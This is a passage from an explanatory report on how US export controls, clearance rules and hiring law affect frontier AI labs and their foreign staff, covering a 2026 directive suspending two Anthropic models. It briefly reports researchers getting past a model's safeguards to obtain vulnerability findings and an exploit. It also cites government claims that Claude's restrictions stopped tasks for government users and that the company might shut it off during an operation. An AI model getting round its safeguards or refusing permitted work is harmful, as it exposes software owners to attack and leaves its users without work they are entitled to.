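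Khawam and Schnabel think the company that developed the model and gave the user access is the exporter, at least when it runs the model itself. The user can't be the exporter, because she is the recipient. The company decides who can use the model and what safeguards apply. In civil cases, the government does not have to show that an exporter meant to break the rules, so a company could be liable even if the user tricked the model into answering.

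Khawam and Schnabel accept that many of a model's answers are exempt, because models learn largely from public text and export controls don't cover published information. But a model can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, and some material on public websites may fail the ITAR's narrower test of what is in the public domain. A private reply to one person is also not a publication, even if millions of people use the same chatbot.

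Their organization, the Law Reform Institute, tested the argument on public models from four leading US developers. An expert who used to make such classifications for the State Department judged the answers. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of weapons, in response to plain questions that did not try to get around safeguards. The institute did not publish the categories, to avoid giving people a guide, and nobody built anything to check that the answers were right. It is still unknown how often models produce such information and whether it would help anyone build a weapon.

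The risk is greater inside a lab because employees may use models that are more capable than the public versions and have fewer safeguards. Classifying one piece of technical information can take an expert hours, and a model writes thousands of answers in that time. Labs also cannot always tell in advance whether an answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR, which determines whether a license for a Chinese colleague is realistic. Khawam and Schnabel recommend technology control plans and logs of employees' prompts to internal models and the responses.

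On this reading, most foreign employees could keep using a lab's models for most purposes, since few of them need answers about missiles or radar. In June 2026, the Commerce Department took a much broader approach.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of trusted partners for finding and fixing weaknesses in software.

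Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their report reached the government. On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter that required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The letter, which covered the company's own foreign employees, arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The department gave the company 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

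Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans and businesses and government users in allied countries. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned Anthropic's customers that they might also have to check their own staff. If a company's coding software sent requests to Fable 5 in the background, the company could have made a deemed export each time a foreign employee used the software.

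Administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models altogether, according to a report in The Information that Just Security cites. Industry objections kept the proposal out of an executive order on AI that Trump signed on June 2, ten days before the letter.

A second letter from Lutnick, on June 26, partly lifted the controls. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Restrictions on Fable 5 remained, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic turned Fable 5 back on for users worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two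 weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

### What Anthropic's foreign staff could not do

For two weeks, Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use Mythos 5 unless the company got a license for them. The same restriction applied to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, so between June 26 and June 30 they were allowed to use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, which Anthropic had built for the public.

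Anthropic has said little else about its own staff. Its June 12 statement confirms that the directive applied to foreign employees. Its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), describes the safeguards and the talks with the government but not the effect on staff. Neither names a project that stopped or makes clear whether American employees kept internal access after the public shutdown.

During the ban, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, to stop the technique in the Amazon report. Under the ban's terms, a foreign engineer could have discussed that work or tested ideas on an older model, but would have needed a license to try the technique on Fable 5. It is less certain whether foreign staff could still work on the two models' code or weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)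 says that, on a broad reading, the license requirement could cover foreign employees who develop or maintain a lab's systems, but that a narrower reading is also possible.

Whether the directive covered permanent residents also depends on its wording. Anthropic wrote that it covered "any foreign national", which in everyday use includes permanent residents. Mayer Brown and Just Security, which both analyzed the letter, wrote "foreign person", which excludes them in export-control law. If the letter used that term in its usual sense, permanent residents could still use the models, but the researcher from Hyderabad could not.

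### The government's case

The department used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a license for something the published rules do not list. According to Mayer Brown, this letter relied on two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a provision of the EAR that lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

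Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He would not confirm reports that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such assessments. He also acknowledged that the letter had not gone through the review by other departments that BIS uses for license applications, but said none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

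Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with safeguards, so a method that defeated all of them would have given those abilities to anyone with an account.

The Amazon method, however, did much less than that. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. Anthropic had a stake in the results, but its tests were specific, and the government has not published an assessment that contradicts them. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both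 the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

The government may have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking Mythos?* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said nobody had raised this with the company.

Hoefer thinks the dispute is about what should trigger a control. One answer is that the government should act only if a model lets an adversary do something that other tools do not. The Amazon report was a weak basis for a ban under that test, since a Chinese model could do the same work. The alternative is to control any model with a dangerous ability, whether or not others have it, because nobody can take the ability back once it has spread. That test would justify the June letter more easily, but could also justify a similar letter about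 almost any frontier model.

### The legal objections

Mayer Brown's main objection was that BIS had never before treated remote use of a program as an export. When someone in Toronto types a question to Claude, the weights stay on a server and the user sees neither them nor the source code. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions for years, and they were still on BIS's website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

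Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, is less certain. He thinks export-control powers look broad enough at first glance to cover AI systems, but he calls their use against hosted models unsettled. Someone who can question a capable model at will may get much of the benefit of owning it, so officials have a practical reason to treat access like a transfer of knowledge. But the deemed-export rule refers to releasing technology or source code. Khawam and Schnabel's argument fits that wording well if a particular answer contains controlled technology. A ban on every answer, including help with a spreadsheet, is harder to justify under the same wording.

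It was also unclear what the letter controlled. Earlier rules had dealt with weights or source code, and this was the first time BIS appeared to treat a whole model as controlled technology. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use an item, but the letter did not identify the item. The definition does include the word "models", but Mayer Brown traced that wording back to at least 1996, too early for it to have meant chatbots.

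Another objection concerns the ban's scope. The provision on military intelligence lists particular countries, and Mayer Brown accepted that Mythos's reported abilities gave BIS some factual basis for concern about them. But the letter applied to every foreign person, including British and Canadian citizens, and the law firm knew of no precedent for such a requirement on those grounds. This objection matters most for a lab's staff. The ordinary deemed-export rule can treat an Indian researcher differently from a British one, depending on the technology and the country, but the June letter treated both like anyone else without citizenship, a green card or protected status.

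Legion LegalTech, a customer that took some of these arguments to court, is a San Jose startup that builds AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada. It sued the government in Washington on June 23, asking a judge to cancel the directive, and said it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). The company claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, on which it had built its product, and argued that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act and other statutes, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported. It also said that each day without the model was reducing its ability to survive.

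The current status of *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225, is unclear. The department lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, ending the ban that the company wanted the court to cancel. Courts often dismiss a case as moot in that situation. Legion could respond that the department might impose the controls again, citing Lutnick's statement that he might adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed.

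At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained to Kessler that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked him whether Congress should examine BIS's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models but did not think more regulation meant more security. Under Trump's June order, developers can voluntarily show models to the government up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part.

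BIS could replace such letters with a published control. Mayer Brown suggested a temporary category on the Commerce Control List, with technical thresholds that would apply to every developer. Before a release, a lab could then work out which employees needed licenses and apply for them. Anthropic's foreign employees could lawfully use the new models until the afternoon of June 12, when Lutnick's letter reached the company.

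## How labs sort staff by citizenship, and what employment law allows

Hiring only US citizens would be illegal for most jobs at a frontier lab, even if a manager did it out of worry about clearances and export licenses. Congress passed the main prohibition in 1986, and it is now in the U.S. Code's *Title 8—Aliens and Nationality § 1324b* (2020). It covers hiring, firing and recruitment for a fee, and exempts employers with three or fewer employees.

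### What section 1324b forbids

The section bans discrimination by citizenship status, which is a person's legal relationship to the United States, and by national origin, which is the country that the person or their family came from. A lab discriminates by citizenship status if it rejects a Frenchman because he has only a green card, and by national origin if it rejects a naturalized citizen because he was born in China. For an employer as large as a frontier lab, national-origin complaints normally fall under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 instead.

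The ban on citizenship-status discrimination protects citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, but not people on work visas. An Indian researcher on a work visa therefore cannot use it against a lab that rejects her for lacking a green card, although she could still complain if the lab rejected her for being Indian.

The Frenchman, as a permanent resident, would lose section 1324b's protection against citizenship discrimination if he didn't apply for citizenship within six months of first becoming eligible. He would still be a US person under export-control law. Greenberg Traurig's *Immigrant and Employee Rights at the Department of Justice* quotes the ITAR definition, which covers every lawful permanent resident and anyone else section 1324b protects.

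| Legal status | Protection from citizenship-status discrimination in hiring | US person for export control | Can ordinarily hold a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen, by birth or naturalization | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent resident | Yes, but it can lapse | Yes | No |
| Refugee or person with asylum | Yes | Yes | No |
| Work-visa holder | No | No | No |

An employer may restrict a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it, or if the Attorney General determines that the restriction is essential for doing business with a government agency. A lab that needs an engineer to read classified error reports can rely on this exception, because the clearance rules close that work to nearly all non-citizens. The exception does not cover an engineer who improves the commercial version of the same model, so in practice the lab has to justify each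 restricted job separately.

Employers may also prefer a citizen to a non-citizen when the two are equally qualified. This rule is of limited use to labs because it doesn't apply when interviewers rank the non-citizen higher. A "citizens only" advertisement would also deter non-citizens before anyone had compared the candidates.

An applicant who thinks a lab has broken the law has 180 days to file a charge with the Justice Department's Immigrant and Employee Rights Section. A judge can order the employer to hire the person and to pay lost wages from up to two years before the charge. The statute sets civil penalties, before adjustments for inflation, at $250 to $2,000 for each person in a first case and at up to $10,000 for repeat offenders. These penalties are small for a lab, but lost wages could cost far more, given what labs pay.

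### Why export control does not justify "citizens only"

The export rules do not require employers to hire Americans, although many employers have believed they do. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024), the ITAR and the EAR contain no hiring requirements, only licensing rules for showing controlled material to foreign persons. A "citizens only" rule excludes permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, whom the export rules treat exactly like citizens.

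A lab may still have to find out who is a US person. The department advises employers to ask only people whose jobs involve controlled material, to explain why they are asking, and to keep this check separate from Form I-9, which is used to verify that every new employee may work in the US. The law lets employees choose which valid documents to show for the I-9, and many choose ones that do not reveal their citizenship. An employer that demands proof of US-person status at the same time takes away that choice.

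General Motors hired permanent residents, but until at least September 2021 it required them to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors and Announces a New Resource*. The passport was irrelevant to export control because permanent residents are US persons. From 2019 to 2021 the company also merged its export check with the I-9 process. In 2023 it agreed to pay $365,000 and to separate the two. Even when a lab may ask about citizenship for export control, it can break the law by asking the wrong people or requiring documents it doesn't need.

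In August 2023 the US government sued SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs, and had refused to consider them, from 2018 to 2022. For two of those years, the government said, SpaceX hired only citizens and permanent residents. The jobs included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Sues SpaceX for Discriminating Against Asylees and Refugees in Hiring*. Musk argued that federal limits on sharing national security technology barred the company from hiring anyone other than citizens and permanent residents, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Seeks to Drop SpaceX Anti-Immigrant Hiring Accusations*. He was wrong under the text of the export rules, which count refugees and people with asylum as US persons.

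No judge ruled on that argument. The complaint went to an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases inside the executive branch. SpaceX persuaded a federal court in Texas to halt the proceedings on the grounds that the system of such judges was probably unconstitutional, and the case was paused for more than a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025). In February 2025, a month after President Trump returned to office, the Justice Department asked to withdraw its complaint. The judge dismissed it "with prejudice", which means the department cannot bring the same claims again, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ Drops Case Against SpaceX for Discriminatory Hiring Practices Against Immigrants* (2025).

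The dismissal did not change the law, and the Justice Department has continued to apply it to smaller companies. In November 2025 it signed a *Settlement Agreement* with Jonal Laboratories, a Connecticut company that had a policy from 2020 to 2022 of limiting every job to citizens and permanent residents, partly because it misread the ITAR. The facts resembled those alleged against SpaceX but were much milder, because Jonal had never announced the policy or had occasion to apply it. Jonal denied breaking the law and paid no penalty, but the agreement obliged it to state in its policies that the export rules set no requirements for recruiting, selecting, promoting or keeping any worker, including one who needs a license.

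Other recent cases suggest that the U.S. Department of Justice still holds the view it took against SpaceX but enforces it lightly, mostly through training and rewritten policies. The department's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* describes a naturalized citizen who lost a job offer from an Ohio staffing company after she showed it her naturalization certificate. The company had told her that the job was open only to citizens, and she said it had no legal reason for this restriction. She received $5,600. In March 2026, a manufacturer in Miami promised to correct its incomplete descriptions of who counts as a US person.

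Labs have more freedom with visa holders, whom the ban on citizenship-status discrimination does not protect. An advertisement for "US persons only" excludes them, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies that handle controlled technology to restrict hiring no further than that. The Justice Department's advice is stricter. It tells employers not to use the export rules to limit jobs to people of any particular immigration status, and warns that other federal, state and local laws may apply. The more cautious course for a lab is to consider visa holders, offer one the job if they are the best candidate, and apply for an export license if the work turns out to need one.

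### Enforcement on behalf of American applicants

The largest recent section 1324b case against a frontier lab involved OpenAI and its subsidiary Statsig. In August 2026 they agreed to pay $3.2 million to settle allegations that they had discriminated against American workers by favoring foreigners, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Civil Rights Division Secures Settlement with OpenAI for Discriminating Against U.S. Workers*.

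The case concerned PERM, a process companies use to sponsor workers for green cards. A company must first advertise the job and fail to find a qualified US worker. It usually has someone in the job already and wants to keep them, so it has little reason to attract other applicants. Investigators found that OpenAI left these jobs off its careers website, required applicants to mail paper forms, and advertised on the radio late at night.

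The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with OpenAI concerns five OpenAI job advertisements from 2023 to 2025 and one from Statsig. OpenAI denied the allegations. For three years, it must post such jobs on its website, accept electronic applications and report to the government every six months. Under the agreement, an applicant is "qualified" if they meet the PERM standard, which is lower than OpenAI's ordinary hiring standard. An American whom OpenAI would not normally hire could therefore block a green card for a researcher the company wants to keep.

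The payment comes to more than $320,000 for each of the fewer than ten jobs at issue. General Motors' entire settlement was only slightly more than that per-job amount. The department said the payment reflected what US workers lose when a company shuts them out of lucrative technology jobs. The settlement was the department's thirteenth since it relaunched its campaign on behalf of US workers in 2025. The immigration law firm Klasko points to similar settlements with Facebook in 2021 and Apple in 2023, and to a case against the software company Cloudera that was still ongoing in spring 2026.

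Export and clearance rules give a lab with defense work a reason to help foreign staff become permanent residents and then citizens. But sponsorship through PERM is where the government now looks hardest for discrimination against Americans. If labs become more hesitant to sponsor people, or if more sponsorships fail because a minimally qualified American applies, foreign researchers will remain "foreign persons" under export rules for longer. The settlement is too recent to test this prediction.

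### California's limits on background reports

A lab may also want to investigate people whom the government will never vet, such as a visa holder who works on model weights. Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies if an employer hires an outside firm to prepare a background report. As Just Security explains, the employer must tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report.

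Security specialists object mainly to giving candidates a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the act can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A spy could learn from the report which contacts had aroused suspicion. But an innocent researcher whom the firm has confused with someone of the same name may have no other way to discover the error. Such mix-ups are more likely with common Chinese and Indian names, so the right to a copy probably matters most to the people who would be checked most often.

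The act does not forbid the investigation itself. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 listed vetting staff among the ways the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies could help AI companies. Just Security suggests the government could then keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation about access. That would ease the conflict with California law, but the researcher might never learn why the lab had moved her off a project.

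### What the job advertisements ask for

OpenAI's advertisements for the staff who run its classified program show how a clearance requirement can have the same effect as a citizenship requirement without mentioning citizenship. The company advertised one job, managing secure facilities and the related vetting, in both Washington and San Francisco. The Washington version requires an active Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence and a full-scope polygraph, which covers personal conduct as well as espionage. The San Francisco version, *Industrial Security CSSO/CPSO*, requires the same clearance but no polygraph, and pays $203,000 to $275,000, compared with $182,700 to $247,500 in Washington.

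A permanent resident cannot ordinarily meet either requirement. Most citizens can't either, because the advertisements ask for an active clearance rather than the ability to get one. The colleague from Ohio would probably pass an investigation, but he has no clearance because he has never had a sponsor. Such jobs will go mainly to people who already work for defense contractors, the military or intelligence agencies. The lab chooses to require an active clearance partly for convenience, since it avoids a wait of about eight months, but the exclusion of non-citizens comes from the government's rules.

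These are security jobs, and section 1324b's exception probably covers them because the people in them handle classified programs every day. The same requirement would be harder to defend for a research job. If a lab advertised for someone to speed up its commercial chatbot and required a clearance, it would exclude permanent residents even though no law or contract demanded it. A lawful advertisement for a team that does some classified work could describe that work and require eligibility for a clearance only for the jobs that involve it.

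Both advertisements end by stating that OpenAI does not discriminate by race, religion, national origin and several other characteristics. The list does not name citizenship, although a general phrase about other legally protected characteristics would cover the protection under section 1324b. A permanent resident reading either advertisement could easily miss this protection.

### Technology control plans

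A lab that handles controlled technology has to decide which employees may open which files. Defense contractors, chip makers and universities have long done this with a technology control plan, a set of written procedures for access. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in the plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training, and regular self-evaluation.

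In a simple system, a lab would mark a folder of chip designs as controlled, record which countries' nationals need a license to see it, and block them from opening it without one. Just Security recommends that labs go further and make their checks stricter for employees who could do more damage.

| What the employee can do | Recommended check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work that needs no sensitive access | Immigration status and government blacklists |
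| Question unreleased models, or test models for help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Also a review of travel, contacts and business ties in certain countries |
| Move a model's raw weights or disable its safeguards | Also a detailed questionnaire, a review of foreign influence and finances, and continuous checks, on the pattern of a government clearance |

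The middle level borrows from a section of the ITAR that lets some organizations give foreign employees access to weapons data after screening them for "substantive contacts" with certain countries. Screeners consider conduct, such as how often someone travels to a country or whether they do business there. An Indian citizen who has not been home for years could pass more easily than an American who spends every summer in Shenzhen.

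A lab would have to apply each level of screening to everyone in the relevant jobs. If it reviewed the contacts of only its foreign-born engineers, a naturalized citizen among them could complain of national-origin discrimination. Even if the lab reviews everyone, a naturalized citizen will have more to explain than an American-born colleague.

Screening cannot replace a license where the law requires one, and Chinese nationals cannot expect to get one under the ITAR. Just Security expects labs to keep some employees away from tests designed to draw weapons information out of a model, but to let them use the model for other work. That restriction would be much narrower than the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive to Anthropic, which cut off every foreign person from two models.

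### Microsoft's digital escorts

The news organization ProPublica reported in July 2025 that engineers in China and elsewhere had for years helped maintain Microsoft's cloud services for the Pentagon. These engineers were not allowed into the systems, so they told a cleared worker in the United States, called a digital escort, what to do, and the escort entered the commands.

The arrangement kept the foreign engineers from entering commands themselves, but its security depended on whether the escort understood the commands. ProPublica found that many escorts had far less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. An escort who can't tell a repair from sabotage provides little protection, even if the escort's background investigation was thorough. Microsoft said that it had followed the government's requirements and that its foreign engineers had no direct access to customers' data.

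ProPublica's report described a serious risk rather than a known theft, but it led Microsoft to say within days that it would stop using engineers in China to support the Pentagon's cloud services. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a review and said that foreign engineers from any country should never maintain or have access to the Pentagon's systems.

A frontier lab might be tempted to try something similar. The researcher from Hyderabad may understand a faulty part of the model better than anyone, so she could write a test and ask the colleague from Ohio to run it inside the classified system. Because he is also an expert, he could check her code line by line, which would remove the main technical weakness of Microsoft's program. But he could not show her a classified result. She would have to write the next test knowing only what he was allowed to tell her, perhaps just that the last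 one had failed. Hegseth's response also suggests that even a technically sound version might be politically unacceptable.

### A worked example

The following hypothetical figures illustrate how these rules could affect a whole department.

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers, of whom 40 are citizens, 25 are permanent residents and 35 hold work visas. The clearance rules ordinarily exclude the 60 noncitizens. The deemed-export rules apply only to the 35 visa holders, and only for items that need a license.

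Some citizens will not want a clearance, for example because they object to military work or do not want investigators reading their bank records. If 75% of the 40 citizens are willing, 30 apply. If the government approves 85% of those, the lab has 25.5 cleared researchers on average, or about a quarter of the department.

Suppose also that the researchers work in teams of five and that each member independently has the same 25.5% chance of being cleared. Each member then has a 74.5% chance of not being cleared, so the chance that none of the five is cleared is 0.745⁵, or about 23%. About 39% of teams would have exactly one cleared member, and 38% would have two or more. All five members would be cleared in about one team in 930.

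The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Cleared researchers out of 100 | Teams of five with no cleared member |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 23% |
| 20 citizens instead of 40 | 12.75 | 51% |
| 60 citizens instead of 40 | 38.25 | 9% |
| 50% of citizens willing instead of 75% | 17 | 39% |
| All citizens willing | 34 | 13% |
| 70% of applicants approved instead of 85% | 21 | 31% |
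| 95% of applicants approved | 28.5 | 19% |

The estimated number of cleared researchers is the product of the three assumptions, so halving any one of them would halve the estimate. The share of citizens matters most in the table because it could plausibly vary most between labs, and labs do not publish it. The approval rate matters least within the range shown.

The assumption that people are spread across teams at random matters more than any of these. With 25 cleared researchers and 20 teams, a lab could put all the cleared people on five teams, leaving 75% of its teams with no cleared member. It could also put at least one on every team, which would reduce that share to zero. A lab's managers can therefore move the share well above or below 23%. Concentrating the cleared staff makes the classified work easier to run and keeps most of the lab out of it. Spreading them out gives each team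 someone with access, but on many teams one or two people would then know things that the others may not.

The number of clearances in the example is also high, because it includes one for every willing citizen. A lab may request clearances only for people needed for a classified contract, so a lab with one small contract might have five cleared researchers, however many citizens it employed.

### Promotion, information and authority

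Labs do not publish the personnel records that would show how sorting affects careers, so its effects can only be inferred from the rules. Sorting is most likely to affect promotions. If a classified project becomes important to a lab's revenue, the people who can work on it will have achievements that their colleagues had no chance to match. For example, an American employee might be promoted ahead of a French colleague for rescuing a project that the French colleague was not allowed to join.

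The Frenchman would have little legal recourse. Section 1324b bans discrimination in hiring and firing but does not mention promotion. Title VII does cover promotion, but the Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that its ban on national-origin discrimination does not extend to citizenship as such. He would have a stronger complaint if the lab also passed over French-born citizens. The lab could not use the export rules to justify its decision, because they treat him like a citizen and, as the Jonal agreement makes clear, do not regulate promotion.

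Sorting probably also changes how information moves within a team. After seeing a classified failure, the colleague from Ohio might ask the others to change how the model handles long tables but be unable to tell them why. They could make the change, but they would be less able to suggest a better one or notice that he had misdiagnosed the problem. In the hypothetical lab, 39% of teams have exactly one cleared member, so nobody else on those teams could check that member's reading of the classified evidence.

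Authority may then shift toward whoever has the clearance. If the researcher from Hyderabad leads the team, she is responsible for a model whose most serious errors she cannot examine. A junior colleague with access could make the decisions that matter to the customer, and she would have to rely partly on officials outside the lab to judge his performance. The lab might respond by appointing a cleared citizen above her, or by choosing only citizens to lead such teams.

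Managers can limit some of this. If the nature of a failure is not classified, a cleared engineer can often try to reproduce it with harmless, unclassified documents so that the whole team can work on it. Promotion committees can give less weight to projects that some candidates could not join. The clearance rules require neither measure, and a lab racing its competitors may not want to spend the time and effort on them.

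## Whether citizenship is a good test of security risk

Clearance rules keep non-citizens away from government secrets. Labs also have unclassified secrets, such as model weights and training methods, and some officials think foreign staff put those at risk too. These officials argue that foreign governments want what frontier labs know and can recruit or threaten their own citizens who work there. They conclude that, because a lab cannot investigate every employee in depth, it should use citizenship as a rough measure of who might give in.

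There is good evidence that AI labs' secrets are valuable and that some governments try to get such secrets through employees, but much weaker evidence that citizenship identifies the employees who pose a risk.

### What there is to steal

In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage means taking trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. Ding, a Chinese citizen, had joined Google in 2019. In May 2022 he began copying text from internal files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading them to a personal account, which helped him avoid detection. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 files over about a year. During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and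 then founded another.

The files described the chips, servers and software that Google uses to train large models. Ding's lawyers argued that the files were not secret because thousands of Google employees could open them, but the jury disagreed.

Model weights would be more valuable to a thief than technical knowledge in some ways. A thief who copied them could run the model without paying for its training, and could remove its safeguards. But a newer model may surpass a stolen one within months, while a good method for linking thousands of chips could stay useful for longer. Researchers also carry valuable knowledge in their heads, including which expensive experiments failed.

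Some of the information a lab protects is not worth stealing. In the Fable 5 dispute, for example, Anthropic found that a Chinese model could already identify the same software weaknesses. Foreign competitors can also learn about a model without an insider, either by hacking into the lab's servers or by training their own model on large numbers of answers collected from the lab's model, a technique called distillation. A lab that employed only Americans would still be exposed to both.

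### How governments reach employees

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Lawyers disagree about whether this duty applies to a citizen living in California. The answer may matter less than the pressure officials can exert within China, for example by visiting the parents of a Chinese engineer who works at a frontier lab.

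This kind of pressure does not depend on the engineer's citizenship. China does not recognize dual nationality, and a Chinese citizen who settles abroad and becomes an American automatically loses Chinese citizenship. The naturalized citizen in the earlier example therefore stopped owing any duty under Chinese law in 2019, but his parents still live in Nanjing. Officials could threaten them as easily after he became an American as before. His French teammate is still a foreigner, but the French government is very unlikely to threaten his mother.

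There is little public evidence that China has coerced an employee of a frontier lab in this way. Chinese authorities have often pressured the families of dissidents who live abroad, so they have the means. A successful threat would leave few traces, because the employee and the relatives would have reasons to keep quiet. The lack of known cases is therefore only mildly reassuring.

Recruitment through ambition, money or patriotism is easier to document. Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure on a par with the rest of the world. He also stood to gain from his own company. Governments can make offers like that to people of any citizenship. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI, two of the most damaging spies in American history, were born in the United States and sold secrets to Moscow.

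### The Pentagon's claim about Anthropic's workforce

During Anthropic's lawsuit, the Pentagon applied the argument about foreign staff to Anthropic alone. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, signed a declaration on March 17, 2026, two weeks after Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk. Michael wrote that Anthropic employed many foreign nationals, including many from China, and that this increased the risk because those employees might comply with China's National Intelligence Law. He acknowledged that rival labs also employed foreigners, but said the leadership and conduct of those labs reduced the risk.

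That comparison weakens Michael's argument. The law imposes the same duty on a Chinese engineer at any American lab, and her chief executive's good relations with the Pentagon do not make her parents safer. Good leadership could reduce the risk if it led to better security. But people in the industry regarded Anthropic as strict about insider threats, and the Pentagon's own vetting agency had given it a Top Secret facility clearance. A reputation is weak evidence, since outsiders cannot inspect a lab's controls. Still, Michael needed some reason to think Anthropic's controls were worse than its competitors', and a company's position in a contract dispute is not a reason to think so.

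Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27 without discussing its foreign staff or the Chinese law. She cited the declaration on other points, including Michael's assertion that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude around a military operation, but did not rely on its workforce claim. In her view, Anthropic stood apart only because it had asked the Pentagon questions and publicly explained why it refused the contract terms.

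The omission is striking because the workforce claim came closer to the danger Congress had in mind than the government's main arguments did. The statute in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Pentagon instructions from 2012 said the threat came from foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements. An engineer who planted a flaw on orders from Beijing would fit that description, but Lin held that a company openly insisting on contract terms did not. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was relying on a loss of trust in the company.

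Undisputed evidence in the case also shows limits on what such an engineer could do. Anthropic cannot reach or change a model once the Pentagon has deployed it on its own systems. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new model before deployment, so a saboteur would have to hide a flaw that those tests missed. But the tests do not protect against an employee who copies weights from Anthropic's servers.

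A second case concerned a different statute, which defines the risk more broadly as the possibility that "any person" might sabotage a product, manipulate it or extract data. A claim about employees could easily have fit that definition. On September 25 a divided D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude under that statute in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas's summary of the majority's grounds, at the start of the opinion, cites the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, occasions when they had stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and a dispute over its use in an overseas military operation. The summary does not mention foreign staff.

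On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

### The listening device at OpenAI

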